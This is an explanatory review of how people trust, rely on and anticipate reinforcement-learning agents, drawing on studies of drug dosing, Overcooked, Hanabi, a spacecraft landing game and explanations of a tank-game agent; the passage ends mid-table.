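# Trust, reliance and collaboration with reinforcement-learning agents in healthcare and transport

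## What it means to anticipate an agent and rely on it appropriately

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do from rewards. The agent observes a situation, takes or recommends an action, and receives a score as its reward. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the actions that lead to high scores. Some agents learn by trial, usually in a simulator. Others learn from records of what people did and how it turned out. Researchers have built such agents to advise doctors on drug doses, to adapt courses of radiotherapy, to keep aircraft apart and to drive cars.

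In most of these settings a person can still intervene. A doctor can reject a recommended dose, a controller can route the aircraft differently, and a driver can take back the wheel. This works well only if the person follows the agent when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. People will probably do this better if they can anticipate the agent, that is, tell beforehand what it will do or where it will fail. Whether they can, and how much it helps them, depends a good deal on the setting.

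### How an agent learns a policy

In an invented example, an agent recommends a drug dose every hour for a patient whose blood pressure is too low. The state is what the agent observes each hour (the pressure, the pulse and the last dose), and the action is the dose it recommends. The reward is a number that the designers attach to each result. In this example, an hour earns 1 point if it ends with normal pressure, 0 if the pressure is still too low, and −2 if it is too high. The policy is the rule that gives a dose for every state.

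Suppose a large dose corrects the pressure within an hour, but the pressure overshoots in the second hour and settles in the third. The rewards are 1, −2 and 1. A small dose works more slowly. The pressure is still low after one hour but normal after two and three, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The three-hour totals, 0 for the large dose and 2 for the small dose, are their Q-values in this state. A Q-value is the expected total future reward from taking a given action now and following the agent's policy afterwards. The agent recommends the small dose because it has the higher Q-value.

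Most agents also discount the future. They multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

Q(state, action) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the small dose is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the large dose is worth 1 − 1.8 + 0.81 = 0.01. If γ is below one third, the large dose is worth more, so an agent with the same patients and rewards recommends it instead. The doctor sees only the recommended dose, not the γ that the designers chose.

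The agent has to learn these totals. In one common method, it starts with guesses and corrects them after each step. It adds the reward it has just received to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Over thousands of patients, real or simulated, these updates carry the penalty for the late overshoot back to the estimate for the dose that caused it.

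### Why a learned policy can surprise its users

A doctor who judged each dose by its effect over the next hour would expect the large dose and might well think the agent's small dose was a mistake. The small dose makes sense only when judged over three hours, and real agents often weigh consequences over much longer periods.

Training also rewards results, not resemblance to human practice, unless the designers add credit for it. An agent can therefore learn strategies that no person uses, and agents that train only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that a human partner cannot interpret. A strange action may be a real discovery or the result of a badly written reward, and the two look much alike to an observer. For example, if the designers of the dosing agent had scored an overshoot as 0 instead of −2, the large dose would have scored higher at γ = 0.9, by 1.81 to 1.71,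 and the agent would have recommended it every time.

Agents can also be unreliable in situations that were rare in training. Suppose that in some unusual state doctors had tried each of ten doses on only three patients, and that every dose actually has an even chance of a good outcome. Any particular dose has a one in eight chance of a perfect record, but the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is about 74%. An agent that takes the highest estimate will then pick such a dose on almost no evidence. In common states, luck averages out over thousands of records, so the same agent can be sound for ordinary patients and erratic for unusual ones. This is a serious concern for agents that learn sepsis dosing from hospital records.

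### Trust and reliance

People studied how humans work with imperfect machines long before there were reinforcement-learning agents in healthcare and transport. Lee and See (2004) reviewed this research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as giving the recommended dose or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See link the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit.

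Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

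Reliance can go wrong in two ways, and *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied the usual names for them. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes both failures in automated driving, where a driver with too little trust keeps the wheel when the automation would drive more safely, and one with too much endangers everyone on the road.

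One experiment that Lee and See report suggests that trusting people are not necessarily the ones who misuse machines. Among people working with automation of constant reliability, those who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

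On their account, trust should match what the automation can do. They call this match calibration. Trust also has resolution, which is high when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, which is high when trust follows the capability of a particular function or at a particular moment. Specificity matters most for anticipating an agent. A doctor who knows that an agent is right 85% of the time, and trusts it to exactly that degree, has excellent calibration overall but still doesn't know which patients it will be wrong about.

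Lee and See sort the grounds of trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it), and they list predictability under performance. They also draw on research into close relationships, which found that trust rests first on predictability and only later on dependability and faith. If people treat machines in a similar way, an agent that surprises its users will lose their trust early, when they have little else to judge it by, even if its surprising actions are good.

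### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on what appropriate trust or appropriate reliance is. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between it and appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis later reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found three views of it. Ten of the studies take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based on whether the final answer is right given the advice. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. The remaining two assess whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

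Most of these experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor design. The person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. With a right and a wrong answer at each stage there are eight possible sequences, and the two main views label them differently:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label |
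| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label |

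In the last row, a person who was right from the start and received correct advice receives full credit under the traditional view, even though nothing they did shows that they relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that if a person's first answer agrees with the advice, nobody can infer reliance from what the person does next.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view, and it comes down to two shares:

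- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stays with the right answer.

Both shares are necessary because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who ignores all advice gets the reverse. A design change can also raise one share while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first share by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features of the case. They lowered the second by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The comparison groups differ and the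 intervals are wide, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain, but the examples would have looked like a success if only the first share had been reported.

A single overall score can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment provided no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

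Doses need another measure, because a doctor can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor first chooses a dose of 0.10, the agent advises 0.20 and the doctor settles on 0.15, the weight of advice is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it. If the advice equals the first dose, the formula divides by zero, so the problem of initial agreement arises here too.

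Averaging weight of advice can hide differences in how patients are treated. If one doctor stays at the initial 0.10 and another moves to the advised 0.20, their average weight of advice is 0.5, the same as for two doctors who both choose 0.15, but the patients receive quite different treatment. Weight of advice also measures only how much the doctors relied on the advice, so whether that reliance was appropriate must be established separately.

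When decisions are sequential, it is often hard to tell whether an agent's advice was right. Raees and Papangelis note that most metrics of appropriate reliance come from classification tasks, where each case has a known right answer. A patient's chart doesn't show what the right dose was at three in the morning, since the outcome depends on everything that came after. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and that little research has examined how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system. So the clearest measures come mainly from people who have no stake in the task and are making decisions unlike those reinforcement-learning agents are built for.

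### What anticipation is worth

A person who knows where an agent fails can get better results than one who always follows it. Suppose an agent is right in 85 of 100 cases, and all 15 errors fall among 20 cases that anyone can recognise as unusual. A person working alone is right 75% of the time in every kind of case. A person who always follows the agent gets 85 cases right. One who follows it in the 80 ordinary cases but decides the 20 unusual ones alone gets 95 right, which is all 80 of the ordinary cases and 15 of the unusual ones.

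If the 15 errors are instead scattered evenly, any 20 cases the person singles out will contain about 3 of them. The agent would get 17 of those cases right and the person gets 15, so the total drops from 85 to 83. No rule for singling out cases beats 85, so the person does best to follow the agent every time.

If x of the agent's 15 errors are among the 20 unusual cases, overruling it on those cases gives 80 + x right answers. This is better than always following the agent when x exceeds 5, because the agent then makes more errors than the person on those cases. The errors don't have to form a perfectly clean group, but they must be concentrated enough in some group of cases that the person is more likely to be right there than the agent.

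The idea behind the example, that people need a model of where the system errs, comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the line between a system's successes and failures its error boundary, and defines it formally as a function that marks each input, together with the system's output, as correct or incorrect. The person using the system has a second, mental function that marks the inputs on which they trust it. Where the two functions disagree, the person either accepts an error or rejects good advice.

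Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn such a boundary. Crowd workers played an assembly-line game in which a simulated assistant called Marvin advised whether an object was defective. Accepting the advice earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. At those stakes, accepting paid on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Because the game drew the true labels by a random rule, workers could learn when Marvin failed but not how to do the task themselves.

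On average they learned it, but not steadily. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She learned early that it failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised that colour did not matter only after more mistakes with both colours. Workers earned less when the failures took a longer formula to describe (for example, red squares or small circles rather than red squares alone), and generally less when the objects had more features.

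Noise in Marvin's errors hurt workers' choices more. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of one kind of object and never on the rest, the share of workers choosing well rose over time, but when it failed on 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, the share stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. For the other objects, accepting now earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so even a perfect understanding of Marvin was worth less, and workers learned less from each round.

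This evidence comes from a simulated classifier with errors planted by the experimenters, not from a reinforcement-learning agent. The workers had a button that always gave the right answer, which no doctor has. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the error boundaries look somewhat easier to learn than they were. There also seems to be little follow-up work, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still reports that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. The argument applies readily to a dosing or driving agent, but this evidence does not show whether people can learn such an agent's error boundary in practice.

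One reason for doubt is that the apparent scatter of an agent's errors depends on what the observer knows. Bansal and colleagues observe that the person and the system often work from different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets, while the system has the latest laboratory trends. If an agent fails on patients with a certain trend that the doctor never sees, its errors will look random to her but regular to an engineer who has the data.

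Updates can also make appropriate reliance harder. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper, describes how people build up a picture of a system's competence over many interactions, and how an update can make that picture obsolete. Suppose that the designers retrain the agent in the example so that it is right in 90 cases instead of 85, but the 10 remaining errors are now scattered. A person who keeps to the old rule gets 72 of the ordinary cases and 15 of the unusual ones right, 87 in all, down from 95. Even a person who notices the change and starts following the agent every time gets only 90 right, so the team does worse than before even though the agent has improved.

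Real teams often do worse than the simplest strategy in the example. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) notes that people working with an AI system frequently do worse than the system alone. Its experiments suggest that misjudged competence is one cause. People tend to over-rely on the system when they misjudge its competence and under-rely on it when they misjudge their own. In the example, this means they overrule the agent in the wrong 20 cases.

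### Predictable agents and good agents

Predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be good. An agent that recommends the same dose to every patient is completely predictable, but it may harm most of them. If an agent is right in 99 cases out of 100 and its errors fall at random, a person cannot foresee when it will fail, but someone who is right 75% of the time should still follow it.

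Anticipation also covers two easily confused abilities, predicting what an agent will do and knowing when it is likely to be wrong. A doctor may foresee that the agent will advise 0.20 without knowing whether 0.20 is right. She may also be unable to predict the dose, yet know that the agent is unreliable for patients with failing kidneys. The gain from 85% to 95% comes entirely from knowing where the agent is unreliable. Predicting its actions helps with other things, such as coordinating with a partner or noticing that a machine has malfunctioned, and it can be a step towards learning where the agent fails. But if a doctor can predict every recommendation because it is always the one she would have made herself, the agent makes the same errors she does, and its advice does not improve on her own 75%.

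## Working with a game partner that is hard to predict

Games are a good way to test how much it helps people to anticipate what an agent will do, because researchers can vary how predictable the agent is and see the results within minutes. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) varied an agent's predictability in a missile-defence game. Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, protected cities at the bottom of a screen by shooting down missiles that fell from the top. The agent helped them aim, but only they could fire, and they could take over the crosshair at any time.

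### Predictable errors in a shared aiming task

The researchers scripted the agents instead of training them, so they could control how each one erred. Two agents hit about 70% of the missiles when they played alone in simulations, and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent's aim was always off in the same direction (for example, above and to the right of the target), while the other's errors had no pattern. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. Everyone played once without help and once with each agent, in three 90-second rounds of increasing difficulty.

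Daronnat and colleagues measured how long each person moved the crosshair and took longer times to mean less reliance on the agent. People also rated their trust from 1 to 11 after each round and filled in a workload questionnaire after each session.

| Partner | Missiles destroyed | Seconds the person controlled the crosshair | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
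| Accurate, predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Accurate, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Inaccurate, predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

With the accurate agents, predictability improved every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. People working with the predictable agent destroyed 82% of the missiles, compared with 64% for people alone and about 70% for the agent alone. With the unpredictable agent they destroyed 72%, hardly more than the agent alone. This is probably because a person can learn to correct an aim that is always too high and too far right, but can't learn to correct random errors.

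Predictability made little difference with the inaccurate agents. It lowered workload slightly and left trust unchanged. People controlled the crosshair for about as long as they did with no agent, and destroyed slightly fewer missiles. The researchers think these agents were so inaccurate that people could hardly see how their errors differed, so the experiment is a weak test of whether predictability can compensate for inaccuracy.

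Control time correlated more strongly with trust (−0.80) than the share of missiles destroyed did (0.61). This suggests that designers could use control time to monitor trust without interrupting people to ask. However, the correlation was calculated across agents that ranged from nearly useless to perfect, and it may be much weaker among people who all use the same agent. Like weight of advice, control time does not show whether people relied on the agent appropriately.

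### How self-play creates private conventions

A learned agent's errors are rarely as regular as a constant offset. One reason is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why that success does not necessarily carry over to cooperation.

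An agent that wrongly expects a human to play perfectly can gain from the human's mistakes in a competitive game but lose from them in a cooperative one. In the competitive example, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the human replies badly. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a move worth 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but both get 1 if the human makes a mistake.

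Copies can also settle on arbitrary habits. Suppose two cooks have to walk around a kitchen island. They earn 1 point if they go the same way round and 0 if they go opposite ways and collide. If the partner goes clockwise with probability p, the Q-values are:

Q(clockwise) = p

Q(anticlockwise) = 1 − p

If p, the partner's probability of going clockwise, happens to start at 0.55, clockwise is worth slightly more, so the agent learns to choose it more often. The partner is a copy, so p rises too, and clockwise becomes worth even more, until both cooks always go clockwise. A training run that starts at 0.45 ends with both always going anticlockwise. The reward does not favour a habit that a newcomer could guess, so both pairs get a perfect score even though a cook from one pair would collide with a cook from the other every time.

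Carroll and colleagues looked for this problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for a shared reward. They trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of agents that learned together, and others with a model of human play. To build the model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players' moves.

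Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. Teams with the agent trained on the human model scored significantly higher overall than teams with either of the other agents. They were ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other two groups in the remaining two.

The researchers also describe, more speculatively, what went wrong. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partners until the people gave way. In another kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

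People did learn some of these habits. In a cramped kitchen, the agents always carried finished soup along the same path, even if someone was standing in it, and players learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this learning is why the human-trained agent had a smaller advantage with real people than with a simulated human that could not adapt. If so, people can learn to anticipate an odd partner when its habit is simple and recurs every few seconds. But the experiment measured scores, not how well people could predict the agent's moves.

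### A learned partner in Hanabi

Private conventions matter even more in the card game Hanabi, where players depend on interpreting each other. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The players try to build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Good players read more into a hint than its literal content, and so do agents. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

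*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. Later methods fixed much of this problem for teams of agents, but less of it for teams that included people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists one agent that scored 24.0 with a copy of itself, 21.1 with unfamiliar agents and 9.2 with people. Another agent, Other-Play, scored 24.1, 22.5 and 15.8 in the same three pairings. The test conditions varied, so these figures are only roughly comparable. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on one online platform. That average may be unreliable, since *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon games once a perfect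 score is out of reach.

Other-Play's designers had trained it to avoid private conventions, so it seemed likely to work well with human partners. Siu and colleagues compared it with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, in varying order, without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. In direct comparisons, they trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it played Hanabi better. The three people who reached 24 points with Other-Play all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although their combined scores over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

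Players complained that the learned agent ignored their hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one said. Some reported a low workload with Other-Play, but their comments indicate that this was often because they got frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. A low workload therefore meant something different here than in the aiming task. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, an article about the experiment, adds that players found the agent unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

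The 19 people who rated themselves most experienced judged Other-Play much more negatively than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts work by recognising familiar situations, and that a strange partner makes this knowledge less useful. Their evidence for this explanation is weak, and much less clear than the difference in ratings. They point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot, but the two correlations were close (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play).

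The experiment shows that people can dislike a partner even when they do about as well with it as with another, but it doesn't show that they relied on it inappropriately. A Hanabi player cannot overrule the partner's move. The closest thing to reliance is acting on the partner's hints, which the researchers did not score as right or wrong.

### Training with more varied partners

The main remedy is to train the agent with partners who behave differently. If half the cooks in the island example go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, an agent that commits to one direction earns 0.5 on average, while an agent that watches its partner's first step and then follows earns close to 1. The agent therefore gains by responding to its partner, which it would not if every partner followed the same fixed convention.

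*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, and reports that it performed strongly with human partners in *Overcooked* without any human training data. Carroll and colleagues had raised the objection to their own result that their human model might have helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations, not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely because training in a population had not solved the problem, but Fictitious Co-Play's later success without human data makes it more plausible.

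Variety among training partners helps only if it covers the partners the agent will meet. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, trained Hanabi agents with rule-based partners and found that most played well only with the partners they had trained with, though one particular partner led to a much more general policy. Designers can rarely get enough real people for the millions of games that training takes, so some train agents with models of human play instead.

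A larger Hanabi experiment suggests that success with varied agents is a poor predictor of whether people want an agent as a teammate. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play four games with one of eight agents and four with another. One agent, Any-Play, had learned through a method that rewards diversity and resembles Fictitious Co-Play. Any-Play and Other-Play had the best average scores with unfamiliar agents, about 16 points each, but people rated both low for teamwork.

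Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning. The first version of such an agent learns to act on what the cards and hints literally show, without assuming any convention. Each later version learns to play with a partner who behaves like the version before it. A person who knows the rules can therefore make sense of the basic moves without knowing the agent's history. The ratings also show that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one, which the 2021 experiment had left open.

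The score a person and agent earned together was only weakly correlated with the teamwork rating (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Some moves seemed to bother people more than others. Players could press a button whenever their partner's last move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent's attempt to play a card, 43% came after it tried to play a card already known to be unplayable.

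Siu and colleagues also estimate that each one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable is associated with a 9-point drop on a 35-point teamwork scale. Apart from the random agent, no agent did this more than about 0.5% of the time on average, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. Most of the study's measures also have only one value per agent, so the correlations are based on seven agents, however many people took part.

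They propose training agents to avoid moves that look like blunders, or warning people about such moves and giving the reasons for them. Avoiding these moves can make an agent miss strong ones, since a move that looks like a mistake can turn out to be decisive, as in their example of a famous Go move. Explaining single moves or matching an expert's own style might also reduce the surprise.

Other recent studies test game partners with people or with models that stand in for them, but they do not always measure how well people can anticipate the partner. In *CooT* (2025), players try seven *Overcooked* agents in each kitchen and rank them by performance. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses Hanabi games between 94 people and human, rule-based and learned partners to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. *Unifying Partner and Environment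 Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens in training, and evaluates the agent with models that stand in for people. It also checks whether the agent can predict its partner's next move, which is the reverse of a person anticipating the agent. The gains in Carroll and colleagues' experiment shrank when real people replaced the simulated human, so high scores with simulated partners are only preliminary evidence of how well an agent will work with people.

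### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

A supervisor needs to know when an agent is about to fail. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can predict failure in a game where the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched between half and three quarters of each recorded landing and predicted whether it would succeed. A reinforcement-learning agent had flown 20 of the landings and a human operator the other 20, and the researchers chose recordings so that both had the same success rate.

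The human usually steadied the craft above the centre and then came down, while the agent tended to land outside the flags and then slide between them. When participants knew which of the two was flying, they correctly predicted 61.6% of the agent's successes and 54.2% of its failures, compared with 69.8% and 65.9% for the human. The gap was similar among participants who didn't know, so it probably came from how the agent flew, not from attitudes to machines.

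Since 60% of the landings succeeded, the figures for the agent average about 59%. Answering "success" every time would have scored 60%. The participants did not know the success rate and received no feedback from which to learn it, but watching the agent fly gave them no advantage over this rule.

Participants also did not notice that the agent was harder to predict than the human. When asked how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for both. Those who were better at landing the craft were no better at predicting either pilot, but they thought they were. A person 10 percentage points better at landing expected to be about 2 points better at predicting.

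These numbers give a rough estimate of what would happen if the informed participants could take over whenever they expected the agent to fail. In 100 landings by the agent, 60 succeed. The participants, whose predictions were slightly better than chance, would wrongly expect about 23 of those 60 to fail and correctly expect failure in about 22 of the other 40. If they took over in all 45 cases, they would need to land just over half of them to do better than the agent alone. They had landed only 10.5% of their own attempts. If taking over in mid-flight were as hard as starting afresh, total successes would fall from 60 to about 42.

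The experiment used one agent and one unfamiliar game, and people might have improved with feedback. Still, it suggests that training people to do a task well may not be enough to make them good supervisors of an agent that does it differently.

### From games to hospitals and roads

The people in these experiments had very little time with their partners. In the aiming task, each person spent four and a half minutes with each agent. A doctor or driver may use the same system for months, and could learn its habits in a way that people don't have time to in a brief experiment. Daronnat and colleagues point out that longer use could also make people complacent. More time helps only if people find out when the agent was wrong, and a missed missile is much easier to notice than a wrong drug dose.

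Mistakes in the games also had minor consequences. The Hanabi players in the larger experiment earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, and a lost game harmed nobody, so they could let a strange partner carry on to see what it would do. A doctor cannot explore an agent's errors this way on a patient, so she may learn them more slowly, or overrule unusual advice before she finds out whether it was good. The games cannot reliably show how much reliance would change with higher stakes.

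Most participants were students or other volunteers with little relevant training. The Hanabi experts are the main exception, and their harsh ratings suggest that experience might make professionals less tolerant of strange advice. But the comparison is not close, because much of a Hanabi player's expertise consists of conventions shared with other players, while a doctor's knowledge of blood pressure doesn't depend on an agreement with the dosing agent.

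The way to make an agent more predictable also depends on why it surprises people. Private conventions arise when several agents adapt to each other in training. This is a plausible risk for automated cars that learn to negotiate junctions with simulated copies of themselves. Human drivers who then meet these cars may not have time to learn their conventions before a collision. A dosing agent that learns from hospital records does not train with partners, so training it with more varied ones would not remove its strange recommendations. These are more likely to come from its reward, its long horizon or a shortage of similar patients.

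## Predicting an agent's next move from its explanations

The students who struggled to predict an agent's spacecraft landings had only watched it fly, and an explanation of its choices might have helped them. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this idea in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), with 124 people and an agent that played a simple strategy game. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer article on the same experiment, analyses how people made their predictions.

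### The tank game

The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack one of the forts, tanks, towns or cities around it, some of them friendly and some hostile. It gained points when enemies lost health, and lost points when it or its friends did. Its health carried over from one map to the next, so an attack that earned many points now could make it die sooner.

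The participants came from Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers divided them at random into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

At each decision, people first saw only the map. They clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They scored one point for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one. Then they saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation of it. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it helped only if people could apply what they learned from it to later moves. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked and filled in a workload questionnaire.

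### How saliency maps and reward bars work

A saliency map marks the inputs that most change the agent's output. Anderson and colleagues made theirs in four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Give the agent the current state and record a Q-value, say 70 points for attacking a large enemy fort.
2. Change one property of one object, such as the fort's size, and leave everything else as it is.
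3. Record the new Q-value. If it is 45, the saliency of the fort's size is |45 − 70| = 25.
4. Repeat this for the other objects and properties, and colour each object more brightly the larger the change.

Each of five properties, including size, health and whether an object was a friend or an enemy, had a separate map. The researchers divided each value by the largest one they had found for that kind of map in 16,855 games. Brightness therefore shows how large an effect is relative to that maximum, not how many points it is worth. The maps also don't show the direction of the effect. If a fort is bright on the size map, the viewer can see that its size mattered, but not whether it made the attack more or less attractive.

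Reward decomposition shows gains and losses instead. The designers sort the rewards into kinds before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind c. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The dosing agent from the first section can serve as an example. Its rewards fall into two kinds, points for hours of normal pressure and points lost when the pressure overshoots. With γ = 0.9, the parts are:

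| Action | Normal pressure | Overshoot | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dose | 1.81 | −1.80 | 0.01 |
| Small dose | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 |

The totals show only that the agent scores the small dose 1.70 points higher. Splitting them into parts shows that the large dose is slightly better for normal pressure, but its overshoot penalty outweighs that advantage. A doctor who thinks a brief overshoot would be harmless for this patient can then see that she disagrees with the agent about the overshoot penalty.

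The agent updates every part after each step, using that part's own reward R_c:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α (R_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′))

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9. If the old estimate is 100, the reward is 20 and the estimate for the next step is 110, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (20 + 99) = 101.9. All the parts use the same next action, so they still add up to the total.

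The tank agent had six kinds of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. There were four possible targets, so people in the reward-bar groups had 24 bars to read.

### Describing the agent and predicting it

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars seem to have contributed more. Anderson and colleagues found a significant difference between everyone who had seen the bars and everyone who had not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

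The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training it sometimes acted at random, which included attacking its friends, and its Q-values still contained the expected penalties after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants noticed that the agent's predictions included these penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars. Since half of all participants saw the bars, this is unlikely to be chance. There is weaker evidence that saliency maps have a particular strength. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. About half of all participants saw the maps, so that split could easily be due to chance.

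Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. No group was ahead throughout, and none improved over the 14 decisions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation:

| Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst, and people with neither did best |
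| 4 and 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank. Every group scored 25% or less, but the two with reward bars did best |
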